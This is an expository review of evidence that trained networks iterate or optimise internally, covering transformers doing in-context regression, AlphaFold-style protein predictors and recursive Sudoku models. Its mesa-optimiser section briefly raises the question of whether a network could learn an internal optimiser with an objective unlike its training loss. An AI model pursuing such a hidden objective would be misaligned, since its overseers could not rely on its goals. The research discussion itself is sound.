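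They then compared every layer with every iteration of each algorithm. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between the network's and the algorithm's vectors of prediction errors at all positions in a sequence. For a second measure, they fitted a linear rule to the layer's predictions for many new inputs and compared it with the algorithm's estimate of w. They matched each layer to the iteration with the highest similarity. Between layers 3 and 9, the matching Newton iteration increased by about three per layer. The matching gradient descent iteration increased exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The algorithms can't be told apart in the last few layers, because by then the network has practically reached the least-squares solution.

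The ill-conditioned test also suggests that the transformer behaves more like Newton's method than gradient descent. Fu and colleagues gave the inputs a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and chose new random directions for each sequence. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, the same as on well-conditioned data.

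These results rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer. They don't single out Newton's iteration, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that they do. BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, tracked the layers equally steadily. Fu and colleagues also built a transformer that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but the trained network's middle layers can't be following that construction, because each covers about three iterations. The comparison relies on predictions decoded from each layer, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the predictions decoded from earlier ones.

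### Preconditioning and other replies

One reply is that the networks perform preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix alters the gradient before each step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single layer of linear attention with the best possible weights performs exactly one such step. Its proof for two layers covers only weight matrices that are mostly zeros. *Context Collapse* (2026) relies on a similar condition to show that a pass through several layers is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent.

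Fu and colleagues answer that a fixed preconditioning matrix cannot help when the directions of high variance change with every sequence. Preconditioned gradient descent also removes a constant fraction of the error per step, whereas the transformer's progress speeds up.

Both points assume that the preconditioner stays the same during a run, but GD++ recomputes it in every layer. After one layer, S becomes (I − γS)S(I − γS), which contains S³, and after the next it contains S⁹. High powers matter because all these methods approximate the inverse of S by a polynomial in S. Plain gradient descent raises the highest power by one per step, Newton's iteration roughly doubles it, and GD++ can triple it. The findings of von Oswald and colleagues on deeper networks are therefore closer to those of Fu and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Fu and colleagues note that Max Vladymyrov and colleagues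 later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's iteration and reaches second-order rates. Whether to call this gradient descent or Newton's method is mostly a matter of naming, because a gradient step preconditioned by the inverse of the curvature is a Newton step.

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, trained linear-attention networks with up to six layers and plotted their predictions as one coordinate of the new input varied. Within the range seen in training, the predictions fell between those of Newton's iteration and those of a faster, third-order version, as the powers of S would suggest. Outside that range, they departed from the straight line that either algorithm would give. The networks behaved like a second-order method on familiar inputs but had not learned the algorithm itself.

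Giannou and colleagues also considered logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels. Its objective has no formula for the minimum, and Newton's method has to invert a new curvature matrix at every step. They constructed a transformer that does this approximately, using at least 11 layers per step. Trained transformers reached a low loss in far fewer layers than this construction, so they must be doing something else. The training targets were solutions computed with Newton's method, so the experiment also gives little evidence of what ordinary training would produce. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) favours a first-order account of the same task, in which each step uses the gradient's direction but not its length.

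A network may also use neither method. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a tiny transformer fits a line with a slope and an intercept. Its average test error, 0.000058, is about the same as that of four gradient descent steps with a well-chosen step length, but the network seems too simple to carry out four steps. An earlier paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), shows how such a network could compute the least-squares formula directly. The trained network did not quite follow that construction either, and some of its accuracy came from a mechanism the paper does not explain.

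### Mesa-optimisers

Training is an optimisation process, so if it produces a network that runs gradient descent on the examples in its input, one optimiser has produced another. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself optimises. The objective it optimises is called the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the training loss.

The experiments so far trained networks directly on regression, so it is not very surprising to find regression algorithms inside them. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do. In the simplest case, each state s in the sequence is a matrix times the previous state, and the network has to infer the matrix from the sequence. The proposed mesa-objective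 is the squared error of a candidate matrix Φ on all the transitions so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φs(t)‖²

This turns the sequence into a regression problem, with s(t) as the input and s(t+1) as the target. To solve it by attention, the network first has to combine neighbouring states in one token. Linear probes on the first layer's output recovered the previous state almost perfectly.

When the researchers supplied tokens that already contained neighbouring states, a single trained layer of linear attention matched one gradient step nearly exactly, in both its weights and its outputs. In a six-layer version, they could compress the 3,200 parameters of each attention head to 16 with almost no loss of accuracy, but could not connect the resulting formula exactly to an optimiser. They therefore used probes, which decoded the next state better from each successive layer. The probes also became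 better at decoding the current state multiplied by an approximate inverse of S, the quantity that a preconditioned method would need.

Their theoretical algorithm for several layers uses the layers to improve this inverse and then takes one gradient step. In that pure form it would be a clear case of optimisation without refinement, because it produces no draft answer until the end. The improving predictions suggest that the trained networks optimise and refine at the same time. Standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention had nearly the same error as seven steps of the algorithm at every sequence length. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy rather than for resemblance to the network, which makes the match more convincing. But another method of approximating the inverse could produce the same probe results and a similar error curve.

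Better evidence comes from a mistake that the theory predicts. The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples as an alternating sequence of x and y. Because the first layer joins every pair of neighbours, it should also join each y to the next, unrelated x. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sequence is 1, 2, 2, 4, which adds a false example (2, 2) and moves the least-squares slope from 2 to about 1.56. The networks improved as they saw more examples but did worse than regression on the true pairs alone, and their error curve resembled that of least squares with the false pairs included.

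The mesa-objective in these experiments is nearly the same as the training loss, since both measure squared error in predicting the next state. The results therefore show that training on next-step prediction can produce an internal optimiser for a simple quadratic objective. They don't show whether a network would learn an optimiser whose objective is very different from its training loss.

### The dispute over pretrained language models

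Dai and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023). They described in-context learning in language models as implicit fine-tuning, as though the model briefly trained itself on the examples in the prompt. Part of the case is an algebraic duality. If gradient descent trains a linear layer with initial weights W₀, the final weights have the form W₀ + Σ uᵢzᵢᵀ, where the zᵢ are the training inputs and the uᵢ are scaled error signals. Applied to a new vector q, the layer gives

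W₀q + Σ uᵢ(zᵢ·q)

The sum is linear attention with keys zᵢ and values uᵢ. This identity holds for any values, so it does not guarantee that the attention layer performs a gradient step. For that, the values must be the error signals of some loss. Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on language tasks and concluded that models behave similarly after seeing examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning on them.

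Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the field was confusing two claims. The first is that some transformer weights implement gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by training on ordinary text do so on any well-defined task. The constructions and the networks trained only on regression problems support the first claim, but they provide little evidence about a model trained on web pages.

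They point out that the key and query matrices in the one-layer construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and that LLaMA's real matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because the coordinates of a hidden state are arbitrary, and rotating them would remove most of the zeros. Their objection about the number of examples, N, is stronger. The original construction averages the loss, so P contains η/N and the weights would have to change with N. Softmax attention averages over tokens and could supply some of this scaling, but the linear version cannot.

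Their argument from order is more telling. Batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but a language model's predictions change with the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues measured this on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight examples from a news classification task. The model's in-context predictions were more sensitive to order than fine-tuning was, even when fine-tuning used methods that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent but not something similar, because each token in a language model can use only the tokens before it. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues point out that simply stacking gradient-step layers under this restriction gives a biased algorithm that differs from ordinary gradient descent.

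Shen and colleagues also compared the model's output after seeing examples with its output after fine-tuning on them, for four classification tasks. The ten most probable next words overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples also gave poor accuracy (42 per cent on the news task), and using 512 examples raised it to 69 per cent. This is a demanding test of the hypothesis, because they fine-tuned until convergence, for 200 passes, and an internal optimiser might take only a few steps on a small part of the model. They tested two guesses about which part that might be and acknowledge that they couldn't test every possibility. Their results refute the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but leave a narrower version of the hypothesis open.

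### What training can be proved to find

Proofs that training reaches a particular algorithm are rare, and so far they concern very simplified networks. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives one for a different task, finding the direction in which a set of data points varies most. The power method finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the data points, and rescaling it to length 1.

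Wu and colleagues studied one linear attention layer that runs L times and rescales its vectors after every pass. They trained it only on how far its final output was from the correct direction. They proved that gradient descent on the weights leaves only two numbers to learn, and that both grow without limit. As they grow, the part of the old vector that each pass carries over becomes negligible. In the limit, each pass is exactly one power iteration, and the final loss is that of L power iterations. The proof requires a special choice of initial weights and data whose distribution stays the same under any rotation, so it doesn't extend to language models. It shows that training on the final answer alone can produce a known iterative algorithm, with each pass performing one step.

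### Broader uses of "gradient descent"

Recent work has extended the comparison to settings closer to real models, often by using a looser notion of gradient descent. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification with softmax attention. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step gives each class a score of

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

where yᵢ has a 1 for the class of example i and 0 elsewhere. Every example votes for its own class, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the new input. In kernel gradient descent, another similarity function replaces the dot product. If all inputs have length 1, then ‖xᵢ − x‖² = 2 − 2xᵢ·x, so a bell-shaped function of distance is proportional to the exponential of xᵢ·x, which is what softmax attention computes. Softmax then divides by the sum of these exponentials, which amounts to a shorter gradient step when many examples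 lie near the new input. Dragutinović and colleagues report that trained one-layer networks use these solutions.

However, one step of gradient descent from zero is also a weighted vote. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues treat the same softmax formula as the alternative to their mesa-optimiser, because it retrieves similar past cases instead of fitting a rule. The two descriptions differ only from the second step onwards, when only gradient descent would recompute the errors.

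Another line of work recasts the effect of a prompt as a change in weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend a theorem by Dherin and colleagues to any block and any token position in a standard transformer. Let f be the vector that enters a block's feedforward network without the prompt's examples, and g the vector that enters with them. If W is the first weight matrix of that network, then

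(W + ΔW)f = Wg, where ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖²

Adding the examples has the same effect on this layer as leaving them out and changing its weights. Multiplying out the left-hand side confirms this, since fᵀf = ‖f‖². Innocenti and Achour confirmed the full theorem numerically in a five-layer transformer trained on regression. But the identity holds for any nonzero f and any g, including those of an untrained network with a meaningless prompt. It also gives a different ΔW for each new input, because f depends on that input. The one-layer gradient construction instead uses a single Δw for every input, as a learned rule should. The theorem is correct, but it provides no evidence that the weight change lowers an objective.

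Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that list earlier attempts at a task with their scores. They prove that attention can sum the attempts, weighted by their scores, much as the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The match is exact only if the scores average zero and the output layer has a particular simple form. They also tested five open-weight language models on reading comprehension and mathematics. An attempt's score correlated with the change in its probability after the model saw the prompt, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.74. The correlation disappeared when they shuffled the scores, so the models respond to the scores. However, the prompt asked for a higher-scoring output, and a model that imitated the best examples would show the same pattern without estimating any gradient.

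### Several mechanisms in one architecture

Transformers may not use a single algorithm for in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. They varied the number of chains in the training data. With few chains, the network learned to recognise which chain had produced a sequence and retrieve its memorised transition probabilities. With many, it learned to count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that also works for chains absent from the training data. With an intermediate number, it first learned to count and later switched to memorising.

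Each strategy also has a simpler form that uses the frequencies of single states instead of pairs, making four strategies in all. Gibson and colleagues removed connections between the network's components one at a time and found a different circuit for each strategy. A finding about one trained network may therefore not hold for the same architecture trained on more varied data, or even for the same network later in training.

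The mechanism a transformer learns also depends on its training task. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) compared networks trained on copying with networks trained on linear regression. The copying networks developed induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, but the regression networks had none. Language models train on text where copying, recall and many other skills improve prediction, so even a complete account of how transformers solve regression would cover only part of what they do with the examples in a prompt.

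## Protein structure predictors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a specific three-dimensional shape. A structure predictor takes the order of the amino acids and outputs coordinates for the atoms. As in regression, there is a natural objective, because a folded protein generally has low free energy. But calculating that energy accurately takes too much computation, and there are far too many possible shapes to try them all. The networks learn from known structures instead, so if they minimise an energy, it is one they have learned.

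### Where repetition enters

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2. In a blind contest in 2020, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Its inputs include the target sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, a table of sequences from evolutionarily related proteins. Residues (positions in the chain) that touch in the folded protein often mutate together, so correlated columns in the table suggest which residues are in contact.

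The first part of the network, called the trunk, has 48 blocks that update two representations. The sequence representation has a vector for every residue of every sequence in the table, and the pair representation has a vector for every pair of residues. To update the pair (i, j), a block combines the vectors of (i, k) and (j, k) for each remaining residue k. Jumper and colleagues chose this design because distances in space must obey the triangle inequality. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, A cannot be 14 Å from C.

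The structure module then turns the result into coordinates, starting with all residues at the same point and moving them in eight rounds. Recycling feeds the output back into the trunk for another pass. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, the 48 trunk blocks have separate weights, while the structure module's eight rounds share theirs. Recycling reuses the weights of the entire network.

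The structure module and recycling are designed to refine a draft structure. Each round starts from the previous round's coordinates, and training applies the loss repeatedly to these outputs. The trunk is the more interesting case because no part of the training loss is computed on a structure from an intermediate block, such as the 20th.

### Structures from the middle of the trunk

Jumper and colleagues froze the trunk and trained a separate structure module for each of its blocks, so that they could read a structure out of every block. Three recycles, or four passes, gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. The structures improved smoothly after the first few blocks, then stopped improving. LmrP, a protein of 408 residues with two compact parts, or domains, had nearly its final structure within a few blocks, though the packing of the domains took longer. Orf8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein,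 has only 106 residues, but its structure changed several times and needed almost the full depth of the network.

A structure module is a far more powerful readout than a linear probe and can do some of the folding itself. This could explain why a good structure for LmrP appears so early. It is a weaker explanation for the improvement across blocks, because every block's readout had the same design.

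In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) used simpler readouts on OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, with recycling switched off. Their probes predicted the distance between two residues from that pair's vectors alone. For a linear probe, the share of variance explained rose from 0.50 to 0.83 over the first 18 layers, stayed almost level until layer 33, and then rose to 0.93. They also built structures from the decoded distances and compared them with the network's final prediction by TM-score, a similarity measure from 0 to 1 on which a score above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. The average score passed 0.5 by layer 9 and 0.7 by layer 18.

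Improvement was therefore less steady than the AlphaFold trajectories suggest. Between layers 20 and 30, errors grew for residues 5 to 10 Å apart. The plateau may be partly due to the probes, which cannot use information spread over many pairs as a structure module can. The probes' target was OpenFold's own final structure, so the curves show the state approaching the network's answer, which may differ from the true structure. Khire and colleagues reduced this difference by including only proteins that OpenFold predicted fairly well.

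Violations of the triangle inequality are a useful second score because they depend only on the draft. They peaked around layers 6 to 10, fell until about layer 21, peaked again around layers 30 to 34 and then declined. The first rise may be partly an artefact, because a probe with little information predicts similar distances for all pairs, and a triangle with equal sides never violates the inequality. When Khire and colleagues shuffled the probe's errors among pairs at similar distances, violations became more frequent at every layer but rose and fell in a similar pattern. The trend may therefore reflect the size of the errors more than any targeted repair of the geometry.

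The intermediate structures are also a poor guide to how real proteins fold. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, used AlphaFold 2's trajectories for 170 proteins, supplied by its developer, DeepMind, to classify each protein as folding in one step or several. The accuracy was 61 per cent, against 66 per cent for a classifier that used only the length of the chain. The trunk can refine a structure without passing through the shapes a physical chain would take.

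### Two stages in three networks

None of this shows that later blocks use the draft. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using activation patching in three networks with 48-block trunks. The networks were OpenFold; ESMFold, which replaces the table of related sequences with the output of a language model trained on proteins; and Boltz-1, which follows the design of AlphaFold 3. They switched off recycling to study a single pass.

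They worked mainly with two common shapes: the alpha helix, which is a coil, and the beta hairpin, which is two strands lying side by side and joined by a tight turn. They copied hidden states from a hairpin in one protein into a helical region of another, or the reverse, and checked which shape the model predicted. Replacing both representations in all 48 blocks transferred the shape in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 attempts. For the successful pairs, they then patched one representation in one block at a time. The table gives the results, excluding implausible structures.

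| Network | Blocks where sequence patches work | Peak success | Blocks where pair patches work | Peak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0–6 | 35% | 19–42 | 22% |
| OpenFold | 0–7 | 34% | 18–43 | 24% |
| Boltz-1 | 0–3 | 7% | 3–47 | 33% |

In the first stage, the blocks write chemical properties of the residues into the pair representation. When Lu and colleagues cut the path from sequence to pairs in ESMFold's first ten or so blocks, a sequence patch no longer changed the pair representation. They also found a direction in the sequence representation that separates positively from negatively charged residues. Shifting two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges along this direction produced hairpins in 20 per cent of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8 per cent in Boltz-1. Shifts of the same size along a typical random direction produced them in at most 0.2 per cent. Giving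 both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 Å further apart.

In the second stage, the pair representation becomes an approximate map of distances. A linear probe for distance explained about 90 per cent of the variance in late blocks of all three networks. Moving pair vectors along the probe's direction to reduce the decoded distance created hairpins in 16 to 18 per cent of cases. Moving them the opposite way increased the targeted distances by 10.9 Å on average, compared with 0.2 Å for a matched random direction.

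These experiments change the draft during a run, and the answer changes with it. This kind of evidence is missing for NeuroSAT. Together with the improving intermediate structures, the experiments make a good case for refinement in the second half of the trunk. The first stage looks more like preparation, since it supplies the chemical information that later blocks use to work out distances.

Lu and colleagues also infer from the timing of the pair patches that ESMFold normally needs several blocks to fit a changed region to its surroundings. Patches confined to pairs within the hairpin stopped working near the end of the trunk, but patches that also replaced the pairs linking the hairpin to the rest of the chain worked up to the last block.

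Early pair patches failed for a different reason. In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence representation keeps updating the pair state, which drifted back towards its original path. In Boltz-1, these updates stop after block 3, which may be why its pair patches work almost from the start. The three networks therefore perform similar operations in the same order but at different depths.

Their pair representations are also partly interchangeable. After fitting a linear map between two networks, Lu and colleagues could patch states from one into the other. On matched cases, these patches succeeded 20 to 75 per cent as often as patches from the receiving network itself. Transferring only the final pair state to another network's structure module worked better, preserving 65 to 78 per cent of the hairpins. Despite this compatibility, at least two of the networks predicted clearly different distance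 maps for 332 of 1,000 proteins.

### A state that barely changes

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed ESMFold over several recycles. Its sequence representation, which they call the single representation, has one vector per residue. By the first recycle, this representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with its final value at every block they examined. This similarity alone does not show that the network has finished by then or that further recycling is wasted.

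But most of ESMFold's geometric information is in the pair representation. Liu and colleagues used that representation in the last block to explain 69 per cent of the variance in distances between residues, but could explain none of it with the language model's vectors for the two residues. Adding features from the trunk to those vectors raised the score for detecting contacts between residues from 0.64 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not improve detection of whether a residue is buried inside the protein, for which the language model's vectors already worked as well as the trunk's. The single representation thus carries over much of the language model's information about each residue, and the trunk computes the relations between residues in the pair representation. Lu and colleagues found a matching difference in the output when they multiplied each state by a constant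 before the structure module. Scaling the pair state expanded or shrank the predicted protein, while scaling the sequence state had no detectable effect on distances.

A small change in the single representation could still matter. Suppose a state's first entry is always 100 and the sign of its small second entry encodes a yes-or-no answer. The states (100, 1) and (100, −1) give opposite answers, yet their cosine similarity is 0.9998. In ESMFold, the last block's single representation after one recycle differed from its value after three by about 2 per cent of its length. Liu and colleagues attribute a "functional sharpening" to this difference, but the similarity measurement cannot show what the difference does. For the same reason, a high cosine similarity is weak evidence of a fixed point in both ESMFold and looped text models.

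The predicted coordinates are a better guide to whether recycling still matters. Lu and colleagues compared the structures ESMFold predicted after different numbers of recycles with its prediction after the largest number. For proteins of under 100 residues, the predicted structure changed a lot in the first recycle and little afterwards, but for longer proteins it kept changing substantially over several recycles.

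### The learned-energy hypothesis

AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 bring only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suggested that the network needs the alignment to find the rough structure early on, but not to refine it.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function. In their account, related sequences lead it to the right region of the energy landscape, and later stages act as an "unrolled optimizer" that lowers the energy from there. By energy they mean a function that has its optimum near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a given shape, not the literal free energy.

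In a test of whether AlphaFold can judge a structure without evolutionary data, the model received a target sequence and a candidate structure, or decoy, but no related sequences. The decoy was supplied through an input meant for known structures of related proteins, with its own sequence blanked out and most side-chain atoms hidden. Each decoy's score was the product of AlphaFold's two confidence measures and the similarity between the decoy and the output structure.

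On 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to estimate accuracy, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the Rosetta software. Without a decoy or related sequences, AlphaFold's predictions were poor, with an average TM-score of 0.408. It could therefore recognise good structures for proteins whose structures it predicted poorly from sequence alone, as one would expect if it had a good scoring function but a weak search. The score also beat every specialised method on targets from the 2020 contest, which were not in AlphaFold's training data.

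In a further experiment, one copy of AlphaFold generated structures and another scored them, while gradient ascent adjusted the first copy's input to raise the second copy's confidence. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, compared with ordinary runs without related sequences. In *Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics*, a commentary for the American Physical Society, Nourmohammad, Pun and Visani judged the hypothesis likely to be correct.

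### Ranking structures and descending an energy

The decoy experiment is strong evidence that AlphaFold can rank structures. It is much weaker evidence about how the trunk produces one, just as someone can check a solution to an equation without knowing how to solve it. Roney and Ovchinnikov computed their score from the outputs of finished runs, so they did not show that it improves from block to block. In their second experiment, they ran gradient ascent from outside the network. Its success shows that ordinary runs often end well short of the best structure by the network's own score, although a purely local search would also stop short in this way.

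One could test the descent claim by passing the intermediate structure from each block to a second copy of AlphaFold as a decoy. If the trunk descends the learned energy, the second copy's score should rise from block to block. Testing the gradient claim would also require comparing each change in the coordinates with the gradient of that score, using a metric chosen in advance. AlphaFold does include one explicit descent on an energy, after the network has finished, when a conventional physics program adjusts the final structure by gradient descent to remove impossible bond geometry. Jumper and colleagues found that this adjustment does not improve accuracy.

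The existing trajectories fit local descent for some proteins better than for others. LmrP reaches roughly the right structure early and then improves, as the hypothesis predicts. Orf8's structure rearranges repeatedly, which looks more like a wider search. Lu and colleagues describe a protein, 1d20, that ESMFold predicts correctly and OpenFold does not. When they patched ESMFold's state into OpenFold at block 24 or earlier, OpenFold returned to its wrong fold. The correct fold survived only when they patched from block 28 onwards. An optimiser with an accurate energy function should have stayed near the correct structure. But this is a single protein picked from a set of failures, and OpenFold's sequence representation, which still carried its original information, may have overwritten the patch.

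Later work also questions how good the learned energy is. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied 92 proteins that can each take two different folds. In more than 280,000 predictions, versions of AlphaFold found both folds for only 32 of these proteins, although most of the structures were probably in the training data. Of seven proteins outside the training data, they found both folds for one. AlphaFold 2's confidence favoured the lower-energy fold about half the time, no better than chance, and the researchers traced some of the successes to memorised structures.

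These results are strong evidence against the idea that AlphaFold has learned the physical energy of proteins. They are less of a problem for Roney and Ovchinnikov's weaker notion, since a function can separate good structures from bad ones without correctly ordering two real folds of the same protein. But under their definition, the energy should also generally track how likely a protein is to adopt a shape, and for fold-switching proteins it apparently doesn't. *Discontinuous Epitope Fragments as Sufficient Target Templates for Efficient Binder Design* (2025) raises a related doubt, noting that these networks train on fragments cropped from longer chains and citing evidence that the learned function is strongly biased towards local interactions. Such a function could still guide small corrections, but it would be poor at assessing whether distant parts of a protein fit together.

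## Small recursive networks that solve Sudoku

AlphaFold 2's recycling runs the whole network a few times. Some much smaller networks, built for puzzles, repeat their computation dozens or hundreds of times, so researchers can watch an answer form, stall and change. Most of this work uses Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain the digits 1 to 9. As with a logic formula, anyone can check a candidate answer without knowing the solution.

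### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million weights. The paper also introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles on which a good conventional solver backtracks 22 times on average. After training on 1,000 of these puzzles and many shuffled copies of them, HRM solved 55 per cent of the test puzzles, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none.

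HRM's hidden state has two parts, a low-level state L and a high-level state H, each with a vector for every cell. One small transformer, f, updates L, and another, g, updates H:

L ← f(L, H, x)

H ← g(H, L)

HRM updates L twice and H once, then does the same again. These six updates form a segment. The network repeats the segment up to 16 times with the same weights, each time starting from the state where the previous segment ended.

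After every segment, the output layer turns H into a complete grid. Training compares this grid with the solution and adjusts the weights immediately. The next segment continues from the same state, but gradients from its loss do not flow back into earlier segments. *Random Recursive Models* (2026), which describes a related network, calls this scheme a main driver of performance. The scheme also removes the usual doubt about reading answers from intermediate states, because training fits the output layer to the state after every segment, not just the last. However, the loss compares every grid with the finished solution, so it does not require the grids to improve gradually.

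### The one-step gradient

Within a segment, Wang and colleagues simplified training further by sending the gradient through only the last update of L and the last update of H. They justified this by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point, h* = F(h*, x), where F now stands for a whole round of updates. If the weights θ change slightly, the fixed point moves, and differentiating both sides gives

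dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + ...) ∂F/∂θ

J is the Jacobian of F at the fixed point, and the series converges if the powers of J shrink to zero. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I, so it is accurate only if J is small and the state has reached the fixed point. For example, F(h) = 0.5h + θ has its fixed point at 2θ, so the true derivative with respect to θ is 2, but the one-step gradient gives 1. If we replace 0.5 with 0.9, the true derivative is 10 and the one-step gradient still gives 1.

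Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that HRM's state is assumed to reach a fixed point after only four updates. The state was still clearly changing even in a longer run plotted by Wang and colleagues. The paper's replacement for HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), does not depend on this assumption.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

TRM uses a single two-layer network, with about 5 million weights in the Sudoku version. It keeps HRM's two states, which Jolicoeur-Martineau reinterpreted: the high-level state as the current answer in vector form, and the low-level state as a working state. In each cycle, the network updates the working state six times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then updates the answer state once. A segment consists of three cycles, and the gradient passes through all of the last one.

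TRM solved 87.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles using a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of dense layers, to mix information between cells. A version with attention solved 74.7 per cent. Training the MLP version with the one-step gradient reduced its score to 56.5 per cent. Replacing the loops with a numerical solver that searches for a true fixed point also made the results worse, so reaching a fixed point is evidently not essential.

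Only the answer state, not the working state, decodes to a readable grid. Separating the two also helped, since a TRM with a single state solved 71.9 per cent of puzzles. But *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reached 91.2 per cent with one state whose entries change at different speeds, reading the answer only from the slower ones. It may therefore matter more that the answer changes slowly than that it has its own state.

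Weight sharing matters a great deal here, unlike in the ResNets. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a network with 42 different blocks. It solved 93.8 per cent of its training puzzles but only 2.6 per cent of new ones. A network with two blocks, each applied 21 times, solved 32.6 per cent of new puzzles. Repeating this 21-step segment 16 times, with a loss after each segment, raised that to 74.7 per cent.

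### Smooth averages and sudden solutions

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate grids and, in a preliminary reading, thought that its behaviour on Sudoku resembled depth-first search, which tries a possibility and backtracks at dead ends. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM's loss, averaged over the test puzzles, fell smoothly from segment to segment, as one would expect if each segment refined the answer a little. On individual puzzles, however, the loss dropped quickly to a fairly low value, stayed there for many segments, and then either fell abruptly to zero or never reached it.

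The two findings are compatible. Suppose every unsolved puzzle has a loss of 1, every solved puzzle has a loss of 0, and each segment solves a tenth of the remaining puzzles. The average loss then falls smoothly, from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, although no puzzle has a loss between 0 and 1.

Ren and Liu plotted the loss, which gives credit for each correct cell, so the plateau is not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Because the draft does not improve during the plateau, refinement in the strict sense is visible in the first few segments at most.

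They sorted the runs into four kinds by projecting the hidden states onto the two directions in which they vary most:

- In a trivial success, the network finds the solution within the first few segments.
- In a non-trivial success, the state lingers around one point for many segments, then leaps away in a new direction and reaches the solution.
- In a trivial failure, the state wanders or oscillates and the error stays high.
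- In a non-trivial failure, the state converges to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

### Failures on nearly complete puzzles

If HRM has learned fixed points, it should leave a correct answer unchanged. On the hard test puzzles, it kept solutions once it had found them. Ren and Liu then gave it puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, and it kept a correct answer on about 75 per cent of them. On others it found the solution in an early segment and later changed it to a wrong one, and occasionally it failed in every segment on a puzzle with a single blank cell. HRM can also overwrite the given digits, because nothing in its design prevents this.

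They attribute these failures to HRM's training, which uses only very hard puzzles and a one-step gradient that treats each segment as a separate attempt to solve a puzzle outright. The model therefore gets little training in finishing an easy puzzle. When they added a partly filled-in copy of every training puzzle, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 59.9 per cent.

This is good evidence against a general fixed-point property, but weaker evidence against refinement. Here the nearly complete puzzle is the network's input. In an ordinary run, the hidden state may hold a nearly complete draft while the input still has most of its blanks. HRM could therefore be good at finishing its own drafts and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of input.

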